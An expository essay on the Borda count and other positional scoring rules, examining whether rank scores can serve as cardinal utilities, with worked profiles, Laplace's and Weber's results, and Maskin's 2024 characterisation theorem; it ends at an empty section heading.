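# Borda and other rank-based scores as cardinal utilities for ordinal preference data

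## What a rank score is and what it assumes

A rank score is a number that depends only on an option's position in someone's ranking. With four options, first place might be worth three points, second place two, third place one and last place nothing. Adding up the points from everyone's rankings gives each option a total, which looks a lot like a measure of how well it would serve the group. The best-known scheme, the Borda count, has equal steps between neighbouring places and is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and naval engineer. Slovenia uses it to elect two members of its National Assembly, and many sports awards use some variant.

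A ranking contains no information about how much someone prefers one option to the next. Whoever chose the points for each rank also chose the differences between them, and the dispute over Borda's rule is largely about what, if anything, those differences represent.

### Ordinal data and cardinal utility

Ordinal data record which options a person prefers to which others, but not by how much. The numbers 3, 2, 1 and the numbers 1000, 2, 1 describe the same ranking equally well, because changing the numbers loses no information as long as their order stays the same. A cardinal utility assigns each option a number so that the difference between two options' numbers shows how strongly the person prefers one to the other. The size of that difference is the preference intensity.

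A cardinal scale still has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, as temperature does. If someone's utilities for three options are 1, 0.9 and 0, the gap between the middle and bottom options is nine times the gap between the top and middle ones. Doubling all three numbers or adding five to each leaves that ratio unchanged. Squaring them would keep the order but cut the ratio to about four.

Adding utilities across people requires a further assumption, that everyone's utilities are measured in the same unit. If Ann's utilities are 1 for X and 0 for Y, and Ben's are 0 for X and 0.8 for Y, the sum favours X by 1 to 0.8. If we restate Ben's utilities in a unit one tenth the size, Y is worth 8 to him. His preferences are the same, but the sum now favours Y. The choice of zero on Ben's scale doesn't matter, because adding a constant to all his utilities raises both totals equally. Utilitarian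 welfare, the sum or average of everyone's utility for an option, therefore presupposes that we can compare the size of the gaps between Ann's utilities with the size of the gaps between Ben's.

Economists have long disagreed about whether anyone can do that. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) recounts that Kenneth Arrow argued in 1951 against cardinal utilities that are comparable between people, and that this led him to his impossibility theorem. The theorem shows that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of modest-looking conditions. Later theorists avoided this result by assuming comparability, and critics replied that it was unclear when the assumption is justified.

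### Score vectors

A score vector is the list of rank scores for first place, second place and so on down to last. A positional scoring rule adds each option's rank scores over all people and chooses the highest total. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, set out the standard vectors. With four options, four of them look like this:

| Rule | Usual form | Rescaled to run from 1 to 0 |
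|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Veto | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Borda | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| Harmonic | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 1, 0.33, 0.11, 0 |

Plurality counts only first places. Veto counts how often an option is not ranked last. The harmonic vector drops steeply at the top and then flattens out. A randomised rule built on it comes close to the best possible worst-case guarantee on welfare. When the highest total wins, the rescaling in the right-hand column does not change the winner, as Armstrong and Mattei point out. Adding a constant to every entry changes every total by the same amount, and multiplying by a positive number scales every total by the same factor. If a lottery picks the winner in proportion to the scores, adding a positive constant evens out the odds.

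What remains after rescaling is the relative size of the steps, and that can decide an election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* works with the following profile, a profile being the collection of all the people's rankings:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Under plurality, A wins with 8 first places, although 13 of the 21 voters rank A last. Under veto, B and C tie for first because no voter ranks either last. Borda gives A 24 points, B 44, C 38 and D 20, so B wins. B also wins under the harmonic vector.

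More generally, let first place be worth 1, second place s, third place t and last place 0. A wins only if 9s + 5t is below 1, so second and third place must count for very little. B's lead over C is (1 − t) + 4(s − t), which is never negative and reaches zero only under veto. No choice of s and t therefore gives C an outright win, even though C would beat each of the other three in a two-way vote.

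### Three forms of the Borda score

When a person ranks m options, the Borda score of the option in position k is the number of options ranked below it, m − k. First place scores m − 1 and last place scores 0. Dividing by m − 1 gives a normalised score, (m − k)/(m − 1), which runs from 1 to 0 and is the version used in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (2026). This normalised score is also the probability that the person prefers the option to one drawn at random from the others. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019), a paper on programs that plan by trying out sequences of actions, introduces the score as the chance of winning against a random competitor.

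In all three forms, "the others" are the other members of the reference set, the set of options over which we count positions. This set may be larger than the set of options available to choose from.

Option B in the profile above shows why the forms agree for a whole group. We can draw a grid with a row for each of the 21 voters and a column for each of B's three rivals, and tick each cell where the voter ranks B above the rival. Each row has as many ticks as there are options below B on that ballot, so adding up the rows gives B's points. Adding up the columns gives B's votes in the two-way contests: 13 against A, 10 against C and 21 against D. Both methods count the same 44 ticks in 63 cells, so a randomly chosen voter ranks B above a randomly chosen rival with probability 44/63.

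| Option | Points | Votes in two-way contests | Average on the 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 8 + 8 + 8 | 0.38 |
| B | 44 | 13 + 10 + 21 | 0.70 |
| C | 38 | 13 + 11 + 14 | 0.60 |
| D | 20 | 13 + 0 + 7 | 0.32 |

A candidate's Borda score equals its total votes across all two-way contests, up to a constant that is the same for every candidate. *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings* (2023) shows this in one line by switching the order of a double sum. Borda had already proved it for three candidates in *On elections by ballot*, with 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place. A candidate with y first places, x second places and z third places scores 3y + 2x + z points. Since y + x + z is the number of electors, E, this equals 2y + x + E. A first place gives the candidate two votes in the two-way contests and a second place gives one, so the candidate gets 2y + x votes in total, which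 differs from the score only by the constant E.

The probability form is useful when nobody supplies a complete ranking. For data in which people only compare pairs of answers from an AI system, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) computes an option's normalised Borda score by dividing the number of comparisons the option won by the number it took part in.

When a ballot contains ties, an option gets one point for every option below it and half a point for every option tied with it. If someone likes A and B equally, prefers both to C, and prefers C to D, then A and B get 2.5 points each, C gets 1 and D gets 0. The 2.5 is the average of the 3 and 2 points that A and B would get without the tie, and it is also what each would get on average if a coin toss broke the tie. Half points keep the ballot's total at six, whereas giving both options 3 points, or both 2, would give the ballot more or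 less weight merely because it contains a tie. A voter who is indifferent between all four options gives each 1.5 points, which doesn't change the result. Options left off the ballot are harder to score. Half points are right if the voter left off three names because they seemed equally good, but not obviously right if the voter never considered them.

### What equal steps assume

Carla and Dev both rank X above Y above Z. Carla's utilities are 1, 0.9 and 0, so she likes Y nearly as much as X. Dev's are 1, 0.1 and 0, so he likes Y only slightly more than Z. Because their rankings are the same, both receive the rank scores 1, 0.5 and 0. The score for Y is 0.4 too low for Carla and 0.4 too high for Dev.

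Errors of this size can change what a group ought to choose. Suppose one voter ranks X, Y, Z and another ranks Z, Y, X. On the 0-to-1 scale every option has a Borda total of 1, a three-way tie. If Y is worth 0.9 to both voters, its utility total is 1.8 against 1 for each of the others, so it is clearly the best compromise. If Y is worth 0.1 to both, its total is 0.2 and it is the worst choice. The ballots are identical in the two cases, so no rule based only on rankings can distinguish them. If Y is worth 0.9 to one voter and 0.1 to the other, the errors cancel and the Borda totals equal the utility totals.

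Borda argued for equal steps between ranks. On a ballot that reads A, B, C, B's merit could lie anywhere between A's and C's, so he saw "no reason to say" that the elector placed B nearer to one than to the other. He concluded that the two gaps must count the same. He extended the reasoning to four candidates and more, which gives the merits a, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b from last place upwards. To add the ballots together, he also had to assume that a given position has the same value whoever assigns it, which he justified by the equality of the electors.

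The first step places B halfway only because we know nothing else about B. This is a sensible guess, but the ballot would look the same if it were badly wrong. De Grazia (1953), in *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System*, accordingly treats both the equality of voters and the equality of intervals as postulates, and notes that other postulates would yield other weights.

People use the resulting number in three ways, which it helps to keep apart. The first is to order options for a group, and for that purpose the number need not be a utility at all. B wins 44 of 63 comparisons on these ballots, and someone may think that a good basis for choosing B without any opinion on how strongly the voters feel. They would still need to defend using this count rather than another, such as the number of two-way contests won, which would favour C.

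Treating the rank score as a measure of how strongly one person prefers each option to the next requires a stronger assumption. It implies that Carla prefers X to Y as strongly as she prefers Y to Z, which is false.

Comparing gaps between people requires a still stronger assumption, and the comparison can fail even when the scores represent each person's gaps correctly. Someone with utilities 100, 50 and 0 and someone with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0 on the same scale both have even steps, so the scores 1, 0.5 and 0 describe each of them correctly up to a change of unit. But the first person has a hundred times as much at stake. Treating a Borda total as utilitarian welfare therefore requires the gaps to be right both within and between people, or the errors to cancel out.

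### Origins of the rule

Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman and philosopher, described the scheme before Borda, in 1433–34, as a way to elect the king who would become Holy Roman Emperor. Each elector marks 1 for the least suitable candidate, 2 for the next, and so on, and the candidate with the highest total becomes king. Günter Hägele and Friedrich Pukelsheim, who give his text in *The Church, the Councils, & Reform* (2008, edited by Christianson, Izbicki and Bellitto), find no sign that Borda copied it. McLean, Lorrey and Colomer, in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, cite a novel that Ramon Llull wrote in the 1280s, in which one ambiguous sentence may describe adding up the votes from two-way contests.

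Borda read his memoir to the Paris Academy of Sciences on 21 July 1784, a week after the Marquis de Condorcet had announced a book on the same subject. Borda said that he had presented the ideas in 1770, but Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, reports that no historian has found a trace of the earlier version, and doubts that the two men ever had a real exchange. Condorcet objected to Borda's method in his 1785 book with an example of 81 voters and three candidates, which Barnett reproduces in *The French Connection*. A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and C by 60 to 21, yet B wins on Borda's points by 109 to 101. A and B have the same number of last places and B has more firsts, so B stays ahead under any points that value first place above second. Condorcet's objection therefore applies to scoring by position in general, whatever the size of the steps.

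### Five views of the number

One view, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, is that rank scores estimate unobserved utilities, with errors that average out over many people. Another is that the options a person ranks between X and Y are evidence of how much better X is. Some defenders make no claim about strength of feeling and favor equal steps between ranks because equal steps give each person's ranking an equal say. Critics object that adding or removing a third option can reverse the order of two others' scores, even though nobody has changed their mind about those two. Others conclude that anyone who wants to know how strong preferences are should ask people directly.

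## The view that rank scores estimate hidden utilities

Borda placed B halfway between A and C because he saw no reason to place it nearer to either. Pierre-Simon Laplace turned this argument from ignorance into a calculation. He supposed that each elector had an urn with a practically unlimited number of balls and wrote beside each candidate's name a number of balls proportional to the candidate's merit. The candidate with the highest total would win. The ballots, however, show only the order of each elector's numbers. Laplace treated every set of numbers that fits this order as equally likely and gave each position its average. With four candidates, the averages from first place to last are in the proportions 4, 3, 2, 1. Subtracting one from each of these gives Borda's 3, 2, 1, 0.

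In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace presented this as the election method that follows from probability theory if voters are sincere. But he expected voters to rank their favourite's most dangerous rival last, whatever that rival's merit, which would help mediocre candidates.

Laplace's averages are predictions. A score of 0.5 for a middle option is the average utility over everyone who might have submitted the same ballot, including Carla and Dev. It can differ from an individual's utility, as it does for Carla, whose utility for Y was 0.9.

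Laplace also worked out a case in which the same method leads to unequal steps. Suppose an assembly ranks four rival propositions, exactly one of which is true, and each voter divides a fixed stock of balls among them according to how probable each seems. If every division that fits the ranking is equally likely, the average numbers of balls for first to fourth place are proportional to 2.083, 1.083, 0.583 and 0.25, so the step from first to second place is three times the step from third to last. The ballots are the same as before, and the result differs only because the numbers must now add up to a fixed total, which changes the set of numbers that Laplace regarded as equally likely.

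### The general argument

Later authors replaced Laplace's evenly spread merits with any probability distribution that meets two conditions. First, each person's utilities are a separate draw from the same distribution, so knowing Ben's utilities doesn't help predict Ann's. Second, the distribution is neutral, meaning it stays the same if the options swap names, so before seeing any ballots we have no reason to expect people to like one option more than another. One person's utilities for different options may still depend on each other. For example, someone who likes one option a great deal may tend to like the rest less.

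Under these conditions we can calculate an option's expected welfare from the ballots. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the expected welfare of option A is Ann's expected utility for A, plus Ben's, plus everyone else's. Because each voter's utilities are drawn separately, only Ann's own ranking gives information about her utility for A.

Neutrality then lets us ignore everything in Ann's ranking except the position of A. Write down her utilities from highest to lowest, without the names of the options. Since the distribution treats all options alike, every way of attaching the names to this list is equally likely, whatever numbers are on it. If Ann ranks A second, A has her second-highest utility. Which options she ranks first, third and fourth makes no difference to how large we should expect that number to be. The expected welfare of A is therefore

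s(r₁) + s(r₂) + … + s(rₙ),

where r₁ is A's position in the first person's ranking, r₂ its position in the second person's, and s(k) is the expected value of a person's k-th highest utility. Statisticians call the highest, second highest and so on of several random draws their order statistics.

This sum is A's total under a positional scoring rule with the score vector s(1), s(2), and so on. Choosing the option with the highest total maximises expected welfare on every profile, so no rule that uses only rankings can do better on average, however many voters there are.

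### How the distribution sets the steps

The best score for a position thus depends on how people's utilities are distributed. For utilities uniform between 0 and 1, *Optimal Social Choice Functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2012) uses a circle to find the average utility at each position. If five points are placed at random on a circle of circumference 1, the five arcs between neighbouring points have the same average length, one fifth, by symmetry. Cutting the circle at one of the points and straightening it gives an interval from 0 to 1. The other four points represent a person's utilities for four options, and on average they lie at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. These averages are equally spaced, so the best rule is Borda.

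In an exponential distribution, small utilities are common and large ones rare. Its order statistics behave like the lifetimes of light bulbs that fail at random. If four bulbs each last a year on average, then on average the first fails after a quarter of a year, the second a third of a year later, the third half a year after that, and the last after one more year. The expected utilities are therefore 0.25, 0.583, 1.083 and 2.083, the numbers that Laplace found for rival propositions.

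| Utilities | Expected utility, best option to worst | Rescaled to run from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, four options | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| Exponential, four options | 2.083, 1.083, 0.583, 0.25 | 1, 0.45, 0.18, 0 |
| Normal, five options | 1.163, 0.495, 0, −0.495, −1.163 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.29, 0 |

Normal utilities cluster in the middle, so the steps between scores are larger at both ends of the ranking. The scores in the bottom row are still close to Borda's, differing by no more than 0.04. *On the Justice of Decision Rules* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer, 2011) mentions the Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, as a more extreme case. With Cauchy utilities, the best vector tends to give the middle options nearly equal scores, well separated from those of the top and bottom options. This describes only a tendency, because the expected highest Cauchy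 utility is infinite.

With three options, rank scores differ only in the value they give the middle place, on a scale where first place is worth 1 and last place 0. If the distribution of utilities is symmetric, the middle of three draws lies on average halfway between the other two, so Borda is exactly right, as Apesteguia and colleagues point out. The middle place is worth 0.33 for exponential utilities and 0.25 for a Pareto distribution with exponent 3, in which very large utilities are more common. It is worth 0.67 for a mirror-image exponential distribution, in which most options are fine and a few are dreadful.

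These differences can decide who wins. Suppose five people rank A, B, C and three rank B, C, A. Borda gives B 5.5 points and A 5, so B wins. With exponential scores, A still has 5, but B has 4.67. A wins whenever the middle place is worth less than 0.4.

Ballots alone are not enough to determine which scores are right. Under any neutral distribution without ties, all 24 rankings of four options are equally likely, so even a million ballots would not reveal whether a population's utilities are uniform or exponential. Anyone who uses the theorem has to learn the distribution from other evidence or assume it.

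### What Weber and his successors proved

Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, drew each voter's utility for each candidate independently from a uniform distribution. For a very large number of voters, he measured a voting system's effectiveness as the welfare it adds over a randomly chosen winner, divided by the welfare the best candidate would add. Borda's effectiveness with m candidates is the square root of m/(m + 1), according to the results transcribed by the GitHub user endolith in *Some quotes from Weber (1978) "Comparison of Public Choice Systems"*.

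| Candidates | Plurality | Borda | Support or oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0% | 86.6% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 89.4% | 80.8% |
| 10 | 49.8% | 95.4% | 88.1% |
| Limit for very many | 0% | 100% | 92.3% |

In the last column, each voter either supports or opposes a set number of candidates, and Weber chose the best number for each row. With three candidates the number is one, and this ballot narrowly beats Borda. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because the ballot also shows whether the voter's middle candidate is closer in utility to the favourite or to the last, which a ranking leaves out. A voter does best to support the favourite if the middle candidate's utility is below the average of the three, and to oppose the last candidate if it is above.

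Weber's formula also qualifies the idea that errors average out over many people. With three candidates, Borda's effectiveness approaches 86.6%, not 100%, as the electorate grows. The error in a candidate's estimated average utility does shrink as more people vote, but the true differences between the candidates' averages shrink at the same rate, because in this model no candidate has a higher expected utility than another. Adding candidates does help, because an option's rank among ten narrows down its utility much more, on average, than its rank among three. In the uniform model with m candidates, equally spaced scores account for m/(m + 1) of the variance in a voter's utility differences between two candidates, which is three quarters with three candidates and ten elevenths with ten.

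Weber compared Borda only with other scoring systems and a slight generalisation of them. Apesteguia and colleagues compared all rules that take rankings as input. They assumed that each person's utility for each option is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and proved that, for any number of people, the rule with the highest expected welfare uses the expected order statistics as its scores.

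They also judged rules in other ways, such as by the probability of choosing the option with the highest welfare. By that standard, for two people, three options and a family of symmetric distributions, the middle place should be worth a little less than half as much as first place. This changes the result only when the two people have opposite rankings, X, Y, Z and Z, Y, X. Borda leaves all three options tied, while the better rule drops Y and chooses between X and Z. In simulations with up to 100 people and seven options, the scores that maximise expected welfare also gave the highest probability of choosing the best option, so the choice between these two standards doesn't seem to matter much.

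Boutilier and colleagues dropped the assumption that one person's utilities for different options are independent, but kept neutrality. Their proof relies on a theorem by H. Peyton Young, who showed that a voting rule must be a positional scoring rule if it has four properties. It treats all voters alike, and it treats all options alike. If it chooses A for each of two groups, it also chooses A for the combined group. If it chooses only A for one group, enough copies of that group can always outweigh another group. Choosing the option with the highest expected welfare has all four properties, so it is a positional scoring rule.

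They also checked how much welfare Borda loses in the uniform model. Over 1,000 random profiles with 100 voters and three options, the best option's welfare was on average 0.69% higher than that of Borda's choice. This is consistent with Weber's 86.6%, which is the share of the possible gain over a random choice that Borda achieves. With 100 voters, every option has a total near 50, and the best one is typically only two or three points ahead of a random one, so a loss of a third of a point is small relative to the total but noticeable relative to the possible gain.

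### Welfare functions other than the sum

All of this assumes the aim is to maximise the sum of utilities. Someone who cares especially about the worst-off will want different scores, even if they agree about how utilities are distributed.

Armstrong and Mattei prove a more general result for a family of welfare functions called power means. A power mean raises each person's utility to some power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lowering p gives more weight to low utilities until, in the limit, only the worst-off person matters, while raising it leads to a limit where only the best-off person matters. At p = 0 the power mean becomes the geometric mean, which economists call Nash welfare and which favors options that give everyone something.

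The best score for a position is the expected value of the transformed utility at that position. For nonzero p the transformed utility is (Uᵖ − 1)/p, and for Nash welfare (p = 0) it is the logarithm of U. If utilities for four options are uniform, Nash welfare gives scores of −0.25, −0.583, −1.083 and −2.083. These are the expected values of four ranked exponential utilities with mean 1, negated and in reverse order. Rescaled to run from 1 to 0, the scores become 1, 0.82, 0.55 and 0, with the largest step at the bottom. A utilitarian who thinks that utilities are uniform would use equal steps. A score vector therefore combines a belief about utilities with a judgement about how to add them up, and we can't recover either from the vector alone.

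For most values of p, the result is only approximate for a finite group because the p-th root prevents the welfare function from splitting into one term per person. The result becomes exact as the group grows, since each person then changes the mean only slightly and the function behaves almost like a sum. For the ordinary average, the result is exact for a group of any size. Nash welfare also has an exact version, with scores that depend on the number of voters.

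Armstrong and Mattei show that in large groups, veto is the best positional rule at the limit where only the worst-off person counts, and plurality is best at the limit where only the best-off person counts. Both results assume independent utilities and mild conditions on the distribution. In the worst-off case, the person who values an option least has almost certainly ranked it last, so the best choice is the option with the fewest last places. Apesteguia and colleagues similarly found that, for any distribution covered by their assumptions, plurality is the rule most likely to choose the option whose best-off person has the highest utility.

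Scores that work well for adding up votes don't necessarily work well as weights in a lottery. Armstrong and Mattei prove that if a rule draws the winner at random in proportion to the scores, plurality is best for the whole family, given independent voters and a neutral distribution. With plurality scores, the rule is the same as picking a voter at random and electing that voter's favourite. Giving second place some weight moves probability from a voter's favourite to an option that is worth less to that voter and, on average, no more to anyone else.

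### Failures that change the scores

Baharad and Nitzan (2002), in *Ameliorating Majority Decisiveness through Expression of Preference Intensity*, looked for a way to protect minorities from a majority that wins whatever the minority wants. Scoring rules offer some protection, because a highly ranked minority favourite can overtake the majority's. Nitzan and Nitzan (2023), in *Balancing Democracy*, describe two restrictions of this approach: the utilities that a scoring rule implies have an arbitrary form that depends only on the ranking, and everyone has to share them.

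The second restriction is weaker than it looks. The theorem allows Carla and Dev to have different utilities for their middle options, as long as someone who has seen only their ballots would expect the same utility for both. The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer, since no one can infer the distribution from the ballots.

If we can measure the utilities of a sample of people, Boutilier and colleagues suggest finding the scores that would have served that sample best and then using them on everyone's rankings. They tried this on Jester, a collection of joke ratings, using 50,699 people who had rated all eight of the most-rated jokes. They built 100 training profiles of 100 people each and searched for the best score vector. Rescaled to run from 1 to 0, the result was 1, 0.6, 0.56, 0.52, 0.48, 0.44, 0.4, 0. The scores for the six middle jokes are close together and far from those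 for the favourite and least favourite.

The learned scores look nothing like Borda's, yet Borda did slightly better on 406 new profiles. On average, the best joke's total rating was 0.61% higher than that of Borda's choice and 0.86% higher than that of the learned rule's choice. The learned scores had fit the training profiles too closely. This result gives Borda limited support. The percentages depend on where the rating scale has its zero, and Boutilier and colleagues had moved the ratings from a scale of −10 to 10 to one of 0 to 20, which makes every loss look smaller.

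People may also differ in how much is at stake for them. Suppose a road will pass near some villagers, and their utilities come from a range ten times as wide as everyone else's. The expected order statistics for these villagers are then ten times as far apart, so if we can identify their ballots, those ballots should carry ten times the weight. If we can't, and the rankings give no clue to who has more at stake, each ballot could come from either group, and the best scores are the average of the two groups' scores, weighted by group size. If utilities are uniformly distributed in both groups, the steps between the averaged scores are still equal, so Borda remains the best rule when we can't tell the groups apart.

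The theorem also assumes that utilities have a common unit. Someone who doubts that we can compare people's raw utilities may set everyone's best option to 1 and worst to 0. The argument still works, because the rescaled utilities are neutral too, but the scores can change. With three exponentially distributed utilities, the score for the middle place rises from 0.33 to 0.39. The theorem doesn't help someone who rejects all comparisons of utility between people, because there is then no total welfare to estimate.

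### Failures that defeat the argument

If we know in advance that one option is better, or that more depends on it, its position in a ranking is not enough to estimate its utility. Suppose five people have to choose between a flower bed and a clinic. Each person's utility for the flower bed is uniform between 0 and 1, and their utility for the clinic is uniform between 0 and 2. Those who prefer the flower bed do so by 0.33 on average, and those who prefer the clinic do so by 0.78. If three people vote for the flower bed and two for the clinic, the clinic is the better choice, because its supporters' total expected gain is 1.56, compared with 1 for the flower bed's supporters. But with two options, every positional scoring rule is majority vote, so no score vector can select the clinic.

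We could still calculate expected welfare by adding up one number per person. The number would depend on which option the person ranked in each position, so a vote for the clinic would count for more than a vote for the flower bed. This rule may suit a planner with good data, but few people would accept it in an election, where fairness usually includes treating the candidates alike.

Averaging over many people also fails to remove the error if their utilities depend on something they share. Suppose half of a large population ranks the options X, Y, Z and the other half Z, Y, X, like the two voters in the earlier example. If Y is equally likely to be worth 0.9 to everyone or 0.1 to everyone, its expected utility is 0.5, and Borda's three-way tie is correct given what we know. But the estimate for Y is off by 0.4 either way, and more ballots would not improve it. If people's utilities for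 Y were drawn independently, their average would be close to 0.5.

Shared influences also undermine the derivation, because Ben's ballot can now be evidence about Ann's utility. If most people rank an option highly, it may have some quality that benefits even those who rank it low. We then have to estimate Ann's utility from the whole profile, and the best rule may not be a positional scoring rule.

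Armstrong and Mattei tested how much this matters in simulations with 100 voters and 20 options. They searched for the best score vector on 20,000 random profiles and measured its performance on another 20,000. In one set of simulations, the options differed in average utility, from 0.56 for the best to 0.44 for the worst in the milder version and from 0.73 to 0.27 in the stronger one. The best vectors kept roughly the shape of the expected order statistics, but matched it less closely as the options became more unequal. With very unequal options, every standard rule except veto came close to the best possible result, presumably because the best option was easy to spot.

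In another set, voters and options had random locations in a cube or on a sphere, and a voter's utility for an option fell with the distance between them. Voters' utilities are not independent here, since an option near the centre of the cube is fairly close to everyone. The best score vectors were shaped unlike any standard one and differed clearly from the expected order statistics. Even so, Borda did almost exactly as well as the optimised vector in cubes of several dimensions, across the welfare functions tested, and no theorem yet explains why. The search covered only score vectors, so another kind of rule might do better.

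## The view that the options in between reveal intensity

The scores that maximise expected welfare depend on how people's utilities are distributed, which we can't learn from ballots. A ranking may still contain some evidence of intensity. If someone puts three other options between X and Y, we might guess that they prefer X to Y more strongly than if the two were adjacent. Maskin (2024) builds on this idea in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, which proves that the Borda count is the only voting method that meets seven conditions, six of which nearly every familiar method satisfies.

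### Two elections

Maskin imagines three candidates and two groups of voters. At first, 45% of the voters rank X, Z, Y and 55% rank Y, X, Z. Then the first group moves Z to the bottom. With 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, every hundred voters give these totals:

| Rankings | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 rank X, Z, Y and 55 rank Y, X, Z | 245 | 210 | 145 |
| 45 rank X, Y, Z and 55 rank Y, X, Z | 245 | 255 | 100 |

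X is 35 points ahead of Y in the first election and 10 points behind in the second, although every voter orders X and Y the same way in both. This violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the collective order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two. Maskin thinks IIA is too strict here. Z takes no first places from Y, so there is no vote splitting, and Z's position is a clue to how strongly the first group feels about X versus Y. The gap between X and Y may be substantial if Z is ranked between them, and is probably smaller if Z is ranked below both.

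Taking this clue seriously doesn't require equal steps between ranks. Suppose first place is worth 1, second place t and last place 0. In the first election, the 45 voters give X a lead of 45 points over Y, and the 55 voters give Y a lead of 55(1 − t), so X wins whenever t is above about 0.18. In the second election, Y leads for any t below 1. The scores for exponential utilities, with t at 0.33, therefore reverse the order of X and Y between the two elections, as Borda's do.

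### How much a middle option reveals

Maskin assumes that a person's utilities are exchangeable, which is the same neutrality assumption behind the estimates of hidden utilities. Suppose someone's utilities for three options are 10, 7 and 0, and we don't know which number belongs to which option. If this person prefers X to Y, three rankings are possible, and exchangeability makes them equally likely.

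| Ranking | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Z, Y | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| X, Y, Z | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Z, X, Y | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The gap is largest when Z lies in between, because it then runs from the highest number to the lowest. The same is true of any three different numbers. Exchangeability also means that the order of the names tells us nothing about which three numbers the person has, so the comparison still holds when we average over all the possibilities. This gives Maskin's inequality:

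The expected difference in utility between two options X and Y is larger when a third option Z is between them than when it is not:

E( |u(X) − u(Y)|, given that Z is between X and Y ) > E( |u(X) − u(Y)|, given that Z is not between them ).

According to Maskin, this is the only comparison of gaps that exchangeability allows, so we can't tell whether X and Y are further apart when Z is below both or when Z is above both. In the table these gaps are 3 and 7, but if the utilities were 10, 3 and 0, the gaps would be 7 and 3.

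The table also shows that the two smaller gaps always add up to the large one. When Z is not in between, it is equally likely to be above or below, so the average gap is 5, half of 10. With three options, exchangeability therefore implies that the expected gap is twice as large when Z is in between, which is also the ratio in Borda's scores. This holds for any distribution, as long as the averages are finite.

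This supports Borda more strongly than the inequality alone, but only for someone who knows how many options lie between X and Y and doesn't know where the others rank. A ballot shows where every option ranks. If utilities are exponential, the expected gap between X and Y is 1 when Z is below both and 0.5 when Z is above both, so someone who knows where Z ranks can estimate the gap better than by using the average of 0.75. The exact ratio also no longer holds with more options. For four exponential utilities, the expected gaps between options one, two and three places apart, averaged over all such pairs, are 0.61, 1.17 and 1.83. Equal steps would give 0.61, 1.22 and 1.83.

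### Modified independence

Maskin replaces IIA with a weaker condition, modified independence. If two profiles match in how each person orders X and Y and in how many options each person ranks between them, the collective order of X and Y must be the same in both. The collective order can therefore change when someone moves Z out from between X and Y, but not when they move Z from above both to below both.

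The condition is still strong enough to exclude some common methods. In an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Under plurality, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters move Rubio to the bottom, Kasich wins with 60%. No ballot places Rubio between Trump and Kasich, before or after the change, so modified independence requires the order of Trump and Kasich to stay the same, and plurality violates it. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, fails a similar test. Maskin concludes that we can prevent this kind of spoiler without adopting the whole of IIA.

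But modified independence requires a one-place gap at the top of a ballot to count the same as a one-place gap at the bottom, and the inequality doesn't support this. Exchangeability doesn't show which gap is larger, but that is no reason to think they are equal.

Someone with evidence about utilities may therefore have good reason to reject modified independence. If five people rank A, B, C and three rank B, C, A, exponential scores put A ahead of B by 5 to 4.67. If the five then move C from the bottom to the top, B leads by 3 to 1.67. Modified independence forbids this reversal because the number of options between A and B hasn't changed on any ballot. Maskin defends the condition by arguing that such moves provide no further information about intensity when we don't know the distribution. That is a reason to ignore them when we know nothing else, much like Borda's reason for placing the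 middle option halfway.

### The theorem

Maskin considers methods that turn any profile of rankings without ties into a collective ranking, which may contain ties. The population is infinitely large, so the methods use the share of people with each ranking. The Borda count is the only method that meets all the conditions in the table below. For each condition, the last column gives a method that fails the condition but meets all the others, which shows that the condition is needed. Most of these examples are Maskin's, but the one for ranking consistency is from Gendler (2024), *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*.

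| Condition | What it requires | A method that meets only the others |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method gives a collective ranking for every profile. | Majority rule between each pair, which can go round in a cycle |
| Modified independence | The order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders them and how many options that person ranks between them. | Instant-runoff voting |
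| Anonymity | It doesn't matter who holds which ranking. | Borda with extra weight for some people |
| Neutrality | If the options swap names on every ballot, they swap places in the result. | Borda with a bonus point for one option |
| Positive responsiveness | If X rises relative to Y on some ballots, X doesn't fall behind Y in the result, and a tie between them becomes a win for X. | Declaring all options tied, always |
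| Ranking consistency | If separate groups each reach the same collective ranking without ties, its top option is also the top option for the groups combined. | A three-option rule that gives voters in the larger of two groups more weight |
| Continuity | If X does at least as well as Y in profiles that come ever closer to some profile, it also does so in that profile. | Borda with a different result in one tied profile and its mirror images |

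None of the conditions refers to utility, and only modified independence refers to the options in between. Maskin's inequality is an argument for accepting modified independence, but the proof of the theorem does not use the inequality.

### Where the equal steps come from

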